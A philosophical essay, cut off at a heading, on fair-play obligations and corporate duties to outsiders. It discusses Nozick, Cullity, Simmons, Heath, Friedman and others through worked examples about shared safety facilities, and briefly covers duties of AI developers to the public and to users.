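Robert Nozick rejected the principle of fairness in 1974. He imagined a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system, with each adult taking a day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. One resident has sometimes opened her window to listen. When her turn comes after 138 days, Nozick thinks she needn't take it, because she may have known that a year of her neighbours' entertainment wasn't worth a day of her time.

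Nozick considered adding a condition that the benefits must be worth more to her than her share of the work. He thought this wasn't enough, because she might gain only slightly while the enthusiasts gained a great deal, and she would still have to give up a whole day. Simmons answers that her share could be an hour and theirs a day and a half. That answers the worry about how much she must do, but she can still object that she never asked for the broadcasts. If she owes her neighbours for them, it seems any group could oblige her to contribute by doing her favours.

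Cullity (1995), in *Moral free riding*, gives a purer example. A man leaves his shoes outside his house overnight, and elves repair them extraordinarily well and then bill him. He doesn't have to pay, even if the work is worth the price and the elves charge all their customers the same.

### The fence against tigers

Hart's defenders reply with an example where refusing seems much worse. Tigers threaten a village, and somebody proposes that everyone help collect wood for a fence. One villager refuses. He didn't ask for the fence either, and he can't avoid benefiting from it, but it seems unfair of him to leave the work to the others.

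The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several differences between the fence case and Nozick's cases. Each villager clearly gains more from the fence than they put into it, and the work is divided fairly. The fence can't protect anyone without protecting everyone, so the villagers can't offer it only to those who want it. Nozick's neighbours with the loudspeakers could have hired a hall and let people choose whether to come.

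Richard Arneson built these differences into a revised principle in 1982. On his version, people who have paid their share of a scheme have a right to payment from the other beneficiaries if:

- the scheme supplies a benefit that nobody can withhold from particular people;
- the benefit is worth its cost to each recipient;
- the burdens are fairly divided;
- it isn't feasible to get people to join by offering them private rewards;
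- each recipient has either accepted the benefit voluntarily or had no possible way of doing so.

The political philosopher George Klosko puts more weight on the kind of good, concentrating on "presumptive" benefits, such as physical security, which we can presume everybody wants, whatever else they want. Few people could sincerely claim that everybody wants neighbourhood broadcasts. Protection from serious harm is the best example of a presumptive benefit, so Klosko's approach suits protective measures well, at least when the party asked to contribute is one of the people protected.

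Cullity objects that a list of conditions doesn't explain why refusing to pay is *unfair*. His own explanation starts with a woman who rides the bus without a ticket in a town that trusts passengers to pay. She may harm nobody, since the bus was going anyway. But she gives herself the privilege of free travel, which exists only because other passengers don't take it. Cullity calls this objectionably preferential treatment of oneself.

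The fare evader chose to get on the bus, whereas the villager never chose the fence, but Cullity argues that this difference doesn't explain why she acts unfairly. The paying passengers also chose to get on. She differs from them in that she depends on other people's willingness to pay and won't pay herself, and the same is true of the villager. Cullity admits that two features can be objectionable together when neither is objectionable alone, but he finds no good explanation of how choosing the benefit would make her refusal worse.

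Cullity still has to explain why the man with the repaired shoes owes nothing. He asks what would happen if people treated every relevantly similar demand as binding. Practically everyone would be worse off if people had to pay for any unrequested service that was worth its price, because commerce would become chaotic, but practically nobody would be worse off if everyone had to do a fair share towards preserving things that they all depend on. So the man can ignore the bill, but the villager has to help with the fence. Cullity adds two conditions, that the person gains overall even after paying, and that she isn't refusing in order to raise a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

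### Accepted or merely received?

Simmons thinks this goes too far. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer, the man has received a benefit, but it would be absurd to say he accepted it. Jones's case is different. His neighbours dig a well after their tap water turns yellow. Jones votes against the well, refuses to pay, and then sneaks out every night to fill his bucket. He never consented to the scheme, but he accepted its benefits, so he owes his share.

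Simmons calls the well water "readily available" because Jones could easily have done without it. Other benefits, such as the loudspeakers and the fence, are "open", meaning that people can't avoid them without considerable inconvenience. Simmons thinks a person can accept an open benefit, but only by taking it willingly and knowingly. She must understand that other people's cooperation provides it, and she must think it worth what she would have to contribute.

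Simmons tests this with the example of Willie, who lives in a neighbourhood where residents spend their weekends gardening on community land. Willie likes the result but won't help, saying he would rather have an ugly neighbourhood than give up his free time. His neighbours call him a free rider. Simmons compares him with Sam, a salesman who works in the same streets all week and enjoys them just as much. Nobody would tell Sam to help with the gardening, and Simmons sees no important difference between the two men.

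This example is less of a problem for Cullity than it first appears, because if Willie would be worse off with the gardens and the gardening than with neither, he doesn't gain overall and Cullity excuses him too. Simmons and Cullity disagree about people who would gain overall but don't think so, such as a villager who insists that there are no tigers. Simmons would say that the villager hasn't accepted the fence, and Cullity would say that he ought to realise it is worth paying for.

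*Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* explains why acceptance matters so much to political philosophers. If only people who accept the state's benefits have to obey it, and many don't accept them, fairness can't explain why citizens in general must obey the law. This is no reason to reject Simmons's view when judging a company, because the duty doesn't have to apply to every company. Companies can also rarely plead ignorance. A board that has read a report on what a safety scheme is worth to the company, and what its share would cost, can't easily claim that the company benefited unknowingly.

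### Five firms and one testing facility

Suppose five firms make control software for chemical plants, and each needs somewhere to test it against realistic faults. A shared facility would be worth $30m to each firm and cost $50m in total, so a fair share is $10m. Four firms agree to build it, but the fifth refuses to pay. The four go ahead at $12.5m each and open the facility to the whole industry on the understanding that users pay their share. The fifth firm then tests its software there when the facility would otherwise be empty.

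| | Pays | Gains after paying |
|---|---|---|
| **Each of the four** | $12.5m | $17.5m |
| **The fifth firm** | $0 | $30m |
| **Each firm, if all five paid** | $10m | $20m |

The fifth firm acts unfairly by both using the facility and refusing to pay, even though its visits add nothing to the others' bills. The same is true of the bus passenger. Each of the four has paid $2.5m more than its fair share, and the fifth firm benefits only because the others didn't behave as it did. A sixth firm that neither paid nor used the facility would leave the four with the same bills but treat nobody unfairly.

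Simmons and Cullity would agree about this case, since the fifth firm went out of its way to get the benefit, as Jones did at the well. According to *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, philosophers generally accept that fair play requires people to contribute towards excludable goods. The facility is excludable because the four other firms could lock its door. To put things right, the fifth firm should pay each of them $2.5m, or $10m in total.

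It is harder to say what a firm owes if it never uses the facility. Suppose the tests prevent accidents, the public comes to trust the industry more, and the fifth firm sells more software as a result. This is an open benefit. If it is worth $15m to the fifth firm, paying $10m would leave the firm $5m better off, and Cullity would probably say the firm should pay. Simmons would first ask whether the firm willingly took the benefit, knowing where it came from.

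If the extra trust is worth only $6m to the fifth firm, paying an equal share would leave it $4m worse off, so even Cullity would excuse it from paying that much. But it may still owe a smaller share. If the other four firms still gain $30m each, the total benefit is $126m, and a share of the cost proportionate to the fifth firm's benefit would be about $2.4m.

A firm may also have a good reason not to contribute. If the four offered the facility as a gift, the fifth firm wouldn't take advantage of anyone by using it. If the four were fixing prices and wanted the fifth firm to keep its prices high too, it wouldn't owe them its help, even though a cartel's high prices benefit competitors outside the cartel. And if the facility's standards were designed to keep smaller companies out of the market, the fifth firm could refuse to support it for that reason. But Cullity requires the refusal to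 be a way of raising the objection. A firm that first objects when it is billed, and goes on using the facility, doesn't meet this condition.

Even when a refusal is unfair, the four contributing firms may not simply take the money, though they can lock the door. Cullity argues that if contributors could enforce their own complaints, everyone else would have to be allowed to as well, and practically everyone is better off leaving enforcement to the police and the courts.

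### Whose complaint is it?

Suppose the fifth firm pays each of the other four $2.5m. That settles matters between the firms, but the people who live near the plants are no safer. They couldn't have demanded the payment, because none of the money was theirs, and they would have no say if the four firms decided to waive it. Fair play explains what a firm owes to those who contributed, so it can't by itself explain a debt to outsiders who contributed nothing.

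If no firm that could make the valve tool has made it, none of them is free riding, because none is relying on another's sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that a group could bring a catastrophe on itself in this way without anyone having done wrong, since no member could complain about another. But this applies only if the people who hold back are the ones who suffer. If five firms all decline to build a testing facility and a plant explodes, most of the dead may be neighbours whom nobody asked to contribute. They may have a complaint about the failure to rescue them, or about the harm the software did, but not about free riding.

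So a duty of fair play applies most clearly when four firms have already built the facility and it protects outsiders. Firms have no such duty when nobody has built anything, even though outsiders need the duty most then.

In an intermediate case, four firms are each ready to pay $10m but can't afford more, and the fifth refuses, so the facility never gets built. Nobody is free riding, but the villager's refusal seems unfair as soon as somebody proposes the fence, before it is built. Defenders of fair play think it is unreasonable to make everyone go without an important good when each person's burden is small, or to expect others to bear one's own share. If they are right, the four firms can complain about the fifth's refusal too. The neighbours still can't make this complaint unless they have also contributed something.

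### Does everyone contribute to advanced technology?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that practically everyone has. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies their conclusion would affect. They argue that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, meaning those that are both transformational and hugely valuable, as steam engines were and AI may be. One of their five arguments, about the "global tree of knowledge", has two versions.

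The first version treats science as a joint enterprise that has lasted for many generations:

1. Every new technology depends on knowledge that no single person, company or country could have produced alone. AI, for example, uses the binary logic of Leibniz and Boole.
2. People maintain this stock of knowledge through a practice that aims to improve human life. One of its norms, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call communalism and take from the work of the sociologist Robert Merton, is that those who draw on the stock should add to it.
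3. Technology developers draw on it deliberately, on a huge scale, and make money from the results.
4. Anyone who profits in this way from a joint enterprise owes it a fair return.
5. Publishing research is sometimes too dangerous to be the right return, and it may not be enough even when it is safe. Science also depends on the education and health of the people who will support it in future.
6. Developers should therefore make sure that the material benefits of their technology reach people widely.

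The third step contains the answer to Nozick. Unlike the woman at her window, who received the broadcasts passively, an AI developer makes an industrial effort to collect public knowledge and train its systems on it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that Nozick was asking what people may force others to contribute, so a company could have a duty of fairness that nobody may enforce. They give a similar reply to the objection that developers were born into a world full of knowledge and never chose to join a scientific practice. Lack of consent may be a reason not to coerce developers, but it doesn't cancel what they owe in return for a large benefit.

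This is a good reply to Nozick. On Simmons's view too, the developers are in Jones's position, since they sought out the benefit and took a great deal of it. The difficulty is in moving from a return to science to a benefit for everyone. Jones owes his share to the neighbours who dug the well, not to people in the next town. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point to research on "lost Einsteins", people who would have produced important inventions if they had grown up with the means to do so. That is a reason to pay for schools in poor countries, but it is less obviously a reason to benefit a retired farmer who will never support scientific research.

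The second version is an attempt to count the farmer as a contributor. Building an AI system takes minerals, electricity, transport, public data and an educated workforce, so miners, teachers, railway workers and taxpayers all contribute. Everyone who contributes to an effort should get something back. Developers already pay wages and taxes, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments are fair to all the contributors.

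They are probably right about some contributors, such as badly paid miners. But this supports paying those people properly, and it gives no further claim to someone who has already had a fair price for her work. The argument also leaves out young children and the inhabitants of remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that humanity may own the earth's natural resources in common, in which case a developer who uses them owes everyone something. If it does not, they say, nobody can trace who contributed what, so the best practical policy is to make sure that everyone benefits. That may be a sensible way to make sure that every contributor is paid. But someone who has contributed nothing would then benefit because the records are poor, not because anyone owes her anything.

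The argument from knowledge is also hard to confine to advanced technology. The valve firm uses Newton's mechanics, public roads and engineers who went to state schools. If drawing on common knowledge creates a debt, nearly every company has one, and the size of the debt presumably depends on how much the company has gained.

The other four arguments don't require the beneficiaries to have contributed to the technology:

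- *Human rights and essential goods.* If people need a technology to secure basic rights, such as health, those who control it may have to help provide it.
- *Global benefit and squandered potential.* Developers should share a technology widely when this would do a great deal of good at a comparatively small cost to them.
- *Global circumstances of birth.* It is unfair that people's prospects depend so much on where they were born, and sharing technology is a powerful way to reduce that unfairness.
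- *Global economic institutions.* The rules of the world economy are coercive and unjust, so those who benefit from them or have the power to help should use technology to put this right.

The first two are close to the duty to prevent serious harm, and the last two are about justice between rich and poor. They may give outsiders a claim that fair play can't, but each has to be justified without relying on the idea of a fair return.

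### From a share of the benefits to protection

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish the claim to material benefit from the claim that someone should control a technology's risks, and argue only for the first. They mention a possible further argument, that developers may owe compensation to the people they expose to risk, but don't develop it.

A right to a fair return doesn't by itself include a right to protection. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how developers should provide the return. They mention free or subsidised access, publishing research, and a proposed Windfall Trust that would spend part of the profits from AI on everyone's behalf. A developer could do much of this without publishing any safety tests. Protection could be one form of return, because people experience a lower risk of disaster as a benefit even if somebody else has to run the tests. But if the developer may choose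 the form of return, an outsider can't insist on protection.

Communalism better supports one kind of protective measure, shared knowledge. Under this norm, a developer that built its test method from other laboratories' published tests should publish its own improvements, unless they would help people do harm. If it kept the method secret, the complaint would again belong to those laboratories, even though the public would gain from publication.

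The argument for a fair return could support protection directly in one way. Suppose a woman has contributed to AI through her taxes and her work. AI gives her benefits worth $500 a year but exposes her to risks with an expected cost of $800, so she is $300 worse off because of something she helped to build. It would be odd to call that a return. The developers should either reduce the risk or pay her more, and paying her more won't help if the risk kills her. However, this argument covers only risks that AI developers create, which they already have a duty to reduce because they mustn't harm her. If a developer's technology could protect her from an epidemic the developer did nothing to cause, she might hope for that protection as part of her return, but fairness would let the developer give her something else.

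## What a firm's role in the market permits and requires

Whether a duty to outsiders rests on rescue or on fairness, managers have to meet it with the firm's money. Suppose the valve firm's managers decide to build the $12m tool even though only $3m will come back. In a 1970 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that managers have no business doing such things. He thought they should make as much money as possible for the shareholders while keeping to the law and "ethical custom". He had no objection to a company that improved the town where most of its workers lived, if this made recruitment easier or reduced theft. If the tool brought in $13m, he would have told the managers to build it. His objection to building it at a loss has three parts:

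- The managers would be spending other people's money.
- The firm would lose ground to rivals that spent nothing.
- Executives whom nobody elected would be choosing public ends, which is the job of government.

Each part needs its own answer, because one may not apply to a firm even when the others do. If a firm's sole owner wants the tool, nobody is spending her money against her will, but the firm may still lose customers.

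### Other people's money

Friedman saw managers as the shareholders' agents, people who act on their behalf. Mejia (2020), in *Which Duties of Beneficence Should Agents Discharge on Behalf of Principals?*, accepts this and argues that managers must help some outsiders *because* they act for the shareholders. Nobody may do through an agent what she may not do herself, so a woman who may not walk past a drowning child may not tell her driver to drive past one. Managers should therefore ask what shareholders would want done on their behalf if they accepted the demands of morality, and a survey of the actual shareholders wouldn't settle that.

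It doesn't follow that managers must carry out every moral duty the shareholders have. Mejia distinguishes two kinds of freedom that a duty can leave. *Latitude* is freedom over whom to help, when and how. Wide duties, unlike narrow ones, leave this freedom. *Discretion* is freedom to pass up a particular occasion to do something else one prefers. For example, a woman abroad might overhear a lost tourist asking for directions in a language that only she understands. She has little latitude, since the only useful help is to give him directions now. But she has discretion, because she may sometimes hurry home instead, as long as she doesn't always do so.

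| Duty | Discretion? | Latitude? | Must managers meet it for the shareholders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Giving to charity** | Yes | Yes | No, unless the shareholders have agreed |
| **Rescue in a grave emergency, at little cost** | No | No | Yes |
| **Less urgent rescue, or help for a long-standing business partner** | Yes | Little | Yes, but not on every occasion |

Mejia would leave charity to shareholders because the right amount and the right cause depend on each shareholder's income and concerns, which managers know nothing about. People also express their values by choosing a cause, and a manager who gives on their behalf takes that choice away.

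When only the company can carry out a rescue, its managers must do so on the shareholders' behalf. In Mejia's example, an earthquake leaves thousands of people needing blood. Only one very profitable multinational, which has a network of medical workers who know the difficult terrain, can deliver it in time. A shareholder on another continent could donate her own blood but couldn't get it there, so the shareholders can do their duty only through the company.

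No shareholder could build the valve tool alone either. Building it is a minor sacrifice for a firm that makes $300m a year, but not for one that makes $10m, whose managers may have discretion or no duty at all. On Mejia's account, managers shouldn't normally fund a burns unit instead of the tool, because any shareholder can donate to a hospital. If he is right, many companies have their priorities backwards when they donate freely to good causes but treat the help that only they can give as optional.

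His account is less convincing about who decides what morality requires. He says that managers who keep within moral limits are not imposing their own views on anyone. That is a good answer in the earthquake case, where hardly anybody would disagree about those limits. But if the tool would cost the firm 15% of a year's profit, Scanlon's principle probably requires it and Beauchamp and Childress's probably doesn't. A manager who sides with Scanlon then acts on her own moral opinion with other people's money, which is what Friedman objected to.

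Mejia considers three ways for managers to use their discretion. They could ask shareholders to approve general policies, though these would often be too vague to settle a particular case. They could try to imagine what the shareholders would want, though managers tend to imagine people like themselves. Or they could favour help that also suits the company's strategy, since nearly every shareholder wants a return. Managers who took this last approach would favour the valve tool over an equally useful project that brought in no money.

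### What can the firm afford?

de los Reyes (2022), in *The All-Stakeholders-Considered Case for Corporate Beneficence*, starts from a different view of what managers are for. He assumes that they run a company for its workers, customers and communities as well as its shareholders. In 2019, 181 American chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobby group, that endorsed something like this. If they meant it, managers needn't ask what imaginary virtuous shareholders would want before they help anyone.

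de los Reyes also offers a new reading of Dunfee, whose formula sets a firm's minimum contribution partly by what it already spends on social causes. On this reading, the formula measures what the firm can *afford*, not what victims need. Shareholders have already accepted the social budget, so moving money around within it needn't change the profit forecast. If the valve firm spends $4m a year on museums and sports clubs, a little over two years of that budget would cover the $9m shortfall. The museums would lose out, but the shareholders would have no new complaint.

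So far this shows only that managers *may* build the tool. De los Reyes then appeals to their integrity to argue that they are required to. A manager committed to helping others can pass up many opportunities to do so. But if her company is especially well placed to save lives and can afford to, she can't easily go on claiming that commitment while doing nothing.

He applies this to the refusal of Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna to share the knowledge behind their covid vaccines. Pfizer's mission statement included the aim of making the world healthier, while the other two companies emphasised new kinds of medicine. He concludes that campaigners could accuse Pfizer, but not Moderna, of inconsistency.

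Awkwardly, a company could then owe less by hiring indifferent managers. De los Reyes accepts that his argument doesn't provide a standard for all companies, and says he is writing for managers who already care. His argument may well help such a manager see what her values commit her to. But it doesn't help the households near the plants, because whether the firm owes them protection can't depend on how its managers feel. He also gives no method for working out what a firm can afford. He recommends looking for options that benefit all stakeholders, but the valve tool isn't one of them, since the shareholders lose $9m.

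### Losing ground to rivals

How much the tool would hurt the firm depends on its margins. If the firm has sales of $200m and a profit of $10m, it would have to raise its prices by 4.5% to recover $9m in a year, which might lose it customers. A firm that makes $300m could absorb the loss. In either case, the firm would fall behind its rivals by only $6m, because the tool would also cost them $3m of revenue.

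Friedman's point about rivals is strongest in fiercely competitive markets, where firms rarely have much to spare. A company that earns high profits year after year usually has some protection from competitors, such as patents or customers who can't easily switch. Whether the cost recurs also matters, because a promise to update the tool forever would put the firm at a disadvantage every year.

The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks firms have demanding duties beyond the law. According to *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue 2024), he concedes that a firm that followed all his rules while its rivals ignored them would quickly go out of business. He still holds that other firms' misconduct doesn't cancel a firm's duty, although it may excuse a breach.

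That seems right for duties not to harm people. Competition affects a duty to rescue differently, because whether a firm has that duty depends partly on how much it would have to sacrifice. If building the tool would ruin the firm, it has no duty to build it and so needs no excuse. Competitors can sometimes reduce the competitive pressure by agreeing to act together, though such agreements create other problems.

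### Unelected executives

Friedman compared managers who spend on social causes to an unelected government, because they in effect tax shareholders and then decide how to spend the revenue. This objection is serious when people disagree about the cause. It has less force against the valve tool, because almost everyone wants protection from chemical leaks. But it applies to some other protective measures. For example, a company that scans everybody's messages for malicious links is deciding how much privacy people should give up for safety.

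Some companies already do work that people expect of governments, as the clothing brands did when they introduced building codes after the Rana Plaza collapse. The management scholars Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo argue that such companies have taken on a political role. They want companies to acknowledge this role by discussing their decisions publicly with civil society groups and justifying them to the people affected.

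The philosophers Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty reply that this gives companies even more power, because they help set policy when they should be answering to the people who set it. Hussain and Moriarty would have organisations that represent the people affected make the decisions, and companies carry them out. The Bangladesh agreement was a compromise between these positions. Companies and trade unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization provided a neutral chair.

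Hussain and Moriarty's proposal makes most sense when a measure imposes something on people, as message scanning and building codes do. The valve firm would publish a tool that any plant could ignore, so it hardly needs a public mandate. The firm should still talk to the households, who might know that a siren or a second road out of town would protect them better for the same money.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have suggested letting shareholders vote on a company's social policies. This would help with the complaint that managers are spending other people's money, but it wouldn't make the decision democratic, because votes would depend on how many shares people own, and many people living near the plants own none.

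### Heath's market failures approach

Friedman took it for granted that firms may pursue profit within the rules of the game. Heath asks what justifies this, given that competition often hurts people. He answers that competitive markets tend towards *Pareto efficiency*, a state in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. He then uses this justification to work out what the rules should be.

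Economists have proved that a perfectly competitive market reaches this state. The proof assumes, among other things, that no buyer or seller has power over prices, that making a deal costs nothing, and that no one's production harms third parties, as pollution does. Real markets never meet all these conditions. When a condition fails and the result is inefficient, economists call this a *market failure*. Heath thinks firms must not take advantage of market failures.

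Heath concludes from this that firms should minimise the harm their business does to third parties, reduce the gap between what they know and what their customers know, compete only through price and quality, and not seek tariffs against foreign rivals. The law already requires some of this, but Heath calls it a "somewhat blunt instrument" and thinks firms should follow these rules even where the law doesn't require it.

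If Heath is right, Friedman's complaint that managers spend other people's money fails in some cases. Suppose a firm saves $2m a year by dumping waste in a river. On Heath's view, its shareholders were never entitled to that $2m, so a manager who stops the dumping isn't giving away their money.

### Does leaving the tool unbuilt exploit a market failure?

The valve tool certainly involves a market failure, because the households can't organise themselves to pay for it. The question for Heath's approach is whether the firm profits from this failure.

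One test of whether a firm exploits a market failure is whether it would earn less if the failure were gone. If each household were protected only if it paid, the firm could charge up to $40m in total for a tool that cost $12m, so it would earn more. The failure therefore deprives the firm of an opportunity, and by leaving the tool unbuilt the firm merely declines to cure the failure. The firm that dumps waste in the river does exploit a failure, because it would earn less if it had to pay the people downstream.

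Small changes to the case can alter the answer:

- The firm also cleans up after leaks, and it shelves the tool to protect that business. Part of its profit now depends on the households' inability to pay for prevention.
- The firm buys a start-up that was about to release a similar tool for free, and closes it down. It is now using market power to keep the good from existing.
- The firm knows that a valve it recommends to its customers is prone to fail, and says nothing because a warning would cost it sales. It is profiting from what the customers don't know.

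Heath also says that firms should act as if their markets were perfectly competitive. In such a market the tool would presumably exist, but the households would have paid for it, so this principle doesn't require the firm to build it for free. The rules that Endörfer and Larue report require firms to limit the harm they do to third parties, but none requires firms to provide third parties with free benefits. Wayne Norman, who has developed Heath's approach, similarly separates what firms must do beyond the law from what it would merely be nice of them to do. A critic who thinks the firm must build the tool will have to rely on rescue or fairness.

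### Is efficiency the right standard?

Endörfer and Larue object that even a perfectly efficient market can do terrible harm. In their example, Ann grows red apples and Bob grows blue ones. Blue apples come into fashion, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann, who has no savings, starves. Both the old and new situations are efficient, so there was no market failure and Bob broke none of Heath's rules. Heath could reply that the state should redistribute money to people like Ann. But taxpayers would then lose, and he had recommended efficiency partly because it avoids setting winners against losers.

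They also argue that in real markets Heath asks for either too much or too little. Suppose a factory pollutes a river and sells its goods to the people downstream. The efficient amount of pollution might not be zero, because those people may gain more from cheaper goods than they lose from some pollution. To find the right amount, the factory would have to know how much each person minds the pollution, which is the kind of information a working market would have provided. In places, Heath seems to settle for exchanges that benefit both sides. This asks too little, because even customers whom a monopolist overcharges gain from buying.

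The rules keep moral force even if following them won't produce an efficient market. Endörfer and Larue conclude otherwise, but a factory that is poisoning people can know that it should dump less waste without knowing the ideal amount. Correcting one market failure can make things worse while others remain. If a monopoly pollutes, for example, opening its market to competition may increase output and therefore pollution. That is a reason to check what a rule will do in a particular case before applying it, but not to give up the rules.

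Their own proposal allows any exchange that benefits both sides, within two limits. Firms may not shut people out of the market through racism, sexism or similar discrimination. They also may not exploit a market failure if they know, or should know, that this will cause serious harm they can't justify to the people who suffer it. Workers at a steel mill might reasonably put up with a little smoke in return for good jobs. It would be harder to justify the smoke to people in the next town, who get none of the jobs.

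This version suits outsiders better than Heath's, because it depends on who suffers and what they get in return. Like Heath's, though, it restricts what firms may gain from market failures and doesn't require them to correct any.

### The philanthropy multiplier

If efficiency is what justifies the pursuit of profit, it can also count in favour of some spending that loses money. The *philanthropy multiplier* measures how much other people gain for each dollar the firm gives up:

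multiplier = net positive externalities ÷ (cost − expected revenue)

For the valve tool, the multiplier is 40 ÷ (12 − 3), or about 4.4. A stricter calculation would reduce the benefits by the $3m that the firm's rivals lose, and add to the cost what the firm could have earned by investing the $12m elsewhere. If that return is 10%, or $1.2m, the multiplier falls to 37 ÷ 10.2, or about 3.6.

Any multiplier above 1 means others gain more than the firm loses. Nobody has established how high it must be before the firm has a duty. The multiplier also doesn't show who gains or how much the gain matters to them. At equal net cost, saving four lives valued at $10m each has the same multiplier as saving 400,000 people $100 each.

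Defenders of the multiplier think it can justify unprofitable spending in two situations. In one, the firm takes a gamble that would benefit other people whether or not it paid off. Suppose the valve firm could develop a new sensor for $10m, with an even chance of earning $14m or $2m from it. The expected revenue is $8m, so the expected loss is $2m. If the sensor would also give outsiders safety worth $12m either way, the multiplier is 6.

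When the expected loss is small, a modest error in the revenue forecast changes the multiplier a great deal. Here, the true multiplier is 4 if the managers have overestimated expected revenue by $1m, and 12 if they have underestimated it by the same amount. Managers should therefore also look at the total benefit to outsiders, which is $12m in every case.

In the other situation, the firm has a comparative advantage, meaning it can solve a problem at a lower cost than anyone else. Perhaps the valve firm's software already collects pressure readings from hundreds of plants. A charity that had to negotiate for the same data might need $60m to build the tool. That is more than the $40m of protection the tool would provide, so the charity shouldn't build it, even though the firm perhaps should.

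Firms usually have to estimate their own multipliers because outsiders lack the information, and firms have an obvious reason to estimate in their own favour. Even sincere estimates can be badly wrong. The shoe company TOMS gave away millions of pairs of shoes to poor children, but economists who worked with it on a randomised trial found that the shoes had a negligible overall effect in a place where most children already owned a pair.

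### Could the owners do more good themselves?

Friedman could accept all these figures and still say that the firm should pay the $9m to its shareholders and let them decide how to use it. Suppose a charity produces $10 of benefit for every dollar it receives. If the shareholders gave it the whole $9m, other people would gain $90m, compared with $40m from the tool. The tool's multiplier of 4.4 would then be a poor reason to build it.

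The firm's special competence means that the shareholders can't get the same tool more cheaply from someone else, so if they want to protect people from leaks, they should do it through the firm. But the firm's competence doesn't show that protecting people from leaks is the best use of $9m.

The comparison also depends on how much the shareholders would give. They would have to donate $4m of the $9m to do as much good for others as the tool. If they gave a tenth of the $9m, they would produce only $9m of benefit. But if the managers built the tool because the shareholders would give too little, they would be taking over the shareholders' charity for them, which Mejia says managers shouldn't do without the shareholders' agreement.

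The managers have a stronger case if the households have a claim to be rescued. The lecturer at the pond can't let the child drown, even if keeping his suit dry and selling it would pay to save more lives abroad. If the households are in a similar position to the child, the managers don't need to show that the tool is the best use of $9m. The multiplier is therefore more useful for choosing between things a firm is free to do than for determining what it owes.

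### Duties to users

Users, like shareholders and outsiders, have a stake in how a firm spends its money. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies that develop AI assistants have fiduciary duties to people who use those assistants over long periods. Fiduciary duties are the duties of someone, such as a trustee, whose judgement controls interests that matter a great deal to another person.

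The developer decides how the assistant behaves and what it remembers. Users can't check whether it is working in their interests, and they come to rely on it as they confide more in it. None of this would be enough without an undertaking to act for the user. Lange thinks developers give one through their designs, when they build assistants that present themselves as attentive and concerned for the user. He derives four duties:

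- *Loyalty* forbids the developer to subordinate users' interests to its own or to anyone else's.
- *Care* requires competent decisions, and enough monitoring to notice harms that users can't see for themselves.
- *Good faith* requires the developer to change the assistant only for purposes that fit the relationship users have invested in.
- *Candour* requires it to tell users about important facts and changes.

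A firm can spend money on outsiders and still be loyal to its users. A developer that spends $5m of its profits on publishing a safety test isn't sacrificing its users' interests, but it would be if it took the $5m from the monitoring that shows whether long-term users are becoming delusional or dependent on the assistant. So if Lange is right, part of the budget must go to users first, and only the rest is available for outsiders.

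A developer can also be loyal to its users without helping them to hurt anyone. Mejia holds that agents may not do for shareholders what shareholders may not do themselves, and the same principle should apply to users. An assistant's developer doesn't betray a user by blocking his request for help poisoning a neighbour.

It is harder to say what a developer may do with its users' data. The monitoring that protects users might also reveal dangers to other people, and the developer could help them by acting on what it learns. But Lange points out that monitoring gives the developer more power over users. At the very least, candour seems to require the developer to tell users in advance that it may use what it learns to protect others. Lange limits his argument to the relationship between developers and users, and leaves open what developers owe everyone else.

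### Public benefit charters

Shareholders can also agree in advance that their company will serve some public purpose. In Delaware, they can do so by forming a *public benefit corporation*. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The AI developer Anthropic is one example.

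Such a charter largely answers the complaint about other people's money. Mejia allows managers to fulfil even wide duties if the shareholders have agreed, and people who buy shares in a public benefit corporation have accepted its stated purpose. If the valve firm's charter named industrial safety, its managers could build the tool at a loss without acting against what shareholders had agreed to. A charter that named music education would give them much less support.

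The other parts of Friedman's objection still apply. The firm has to compete with rivals that have no such charter, and its founders and investors chose the public purpose without asking the public.

The charter doesn't give outsiders a legal claim either. Under Delaware law, directors don't owe a duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need either 2% or $2m worth of shares, whichever is less. So although the managers could spend $9m on the households near the plants, the households couldn't sue them if they refused.

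## How much must one firm do when others could act?

Several firms can often supply the same protective measure. If they all contribute, each does its *fair share*. Philosophers disagree about what the willing firms owe when the others refuse, and the answer can determine whether outsiders get any protection.

Suppose a system for detecting toxic gas around a port would cost $40m and prevent 20 deaths. Only four firms have the sensors to build it, and none of them causes the leaks. Each could pay $10m, but two refuse. The system is a threshold good, meaning that partial funding buys nothing, so the two willing firms would have to pay $20m each. If the system isn't built, a willing firm could spend $10m on household alarms, which would prevent two deaths.

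### Murphy's cap

Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, argues that a principle of beneficence shouldn't demand more of a person when she expects others to do less. He calls this the *compliance condition*. Under his own principle, each person must do as much good as she can, but she never has to give up more than she would if everyone did their part.

In the port case, this caps what each willing firm must pay at $10m. When the system does not go ahead, a firm that follows Murphy must still spend its $10m where it will do the most good, which here means buying alarms. The two willing firms would then prevent four deaths between them instead of 20.

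Murphy defends the cap by objecting to who would have to pay without it. If the willing firms' bill doubles when the others refuse, the firms that take their duty seriously pay more because the others do wrong. He doesn't rely on the general complaint that morality demands too much, which his later work dismisses as little more than a defence of the status quo. A defender of a more demanding principle could reply that it treats everyone alike, since it would require just as much of the refusers if they were left with the bill. But the refusers avoid the bill by refusing to do their share.

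The right cap is hard to determine because it depends on who ought to have contributed. If the port authority and 15 shipping companies should have paid too, an equal share is only $2m. If the government should have built the whole system, the firms' share may be zero. A firm could therefore lower its bill for this project by naming more parties who should have helped.

### The case for taking up the slack

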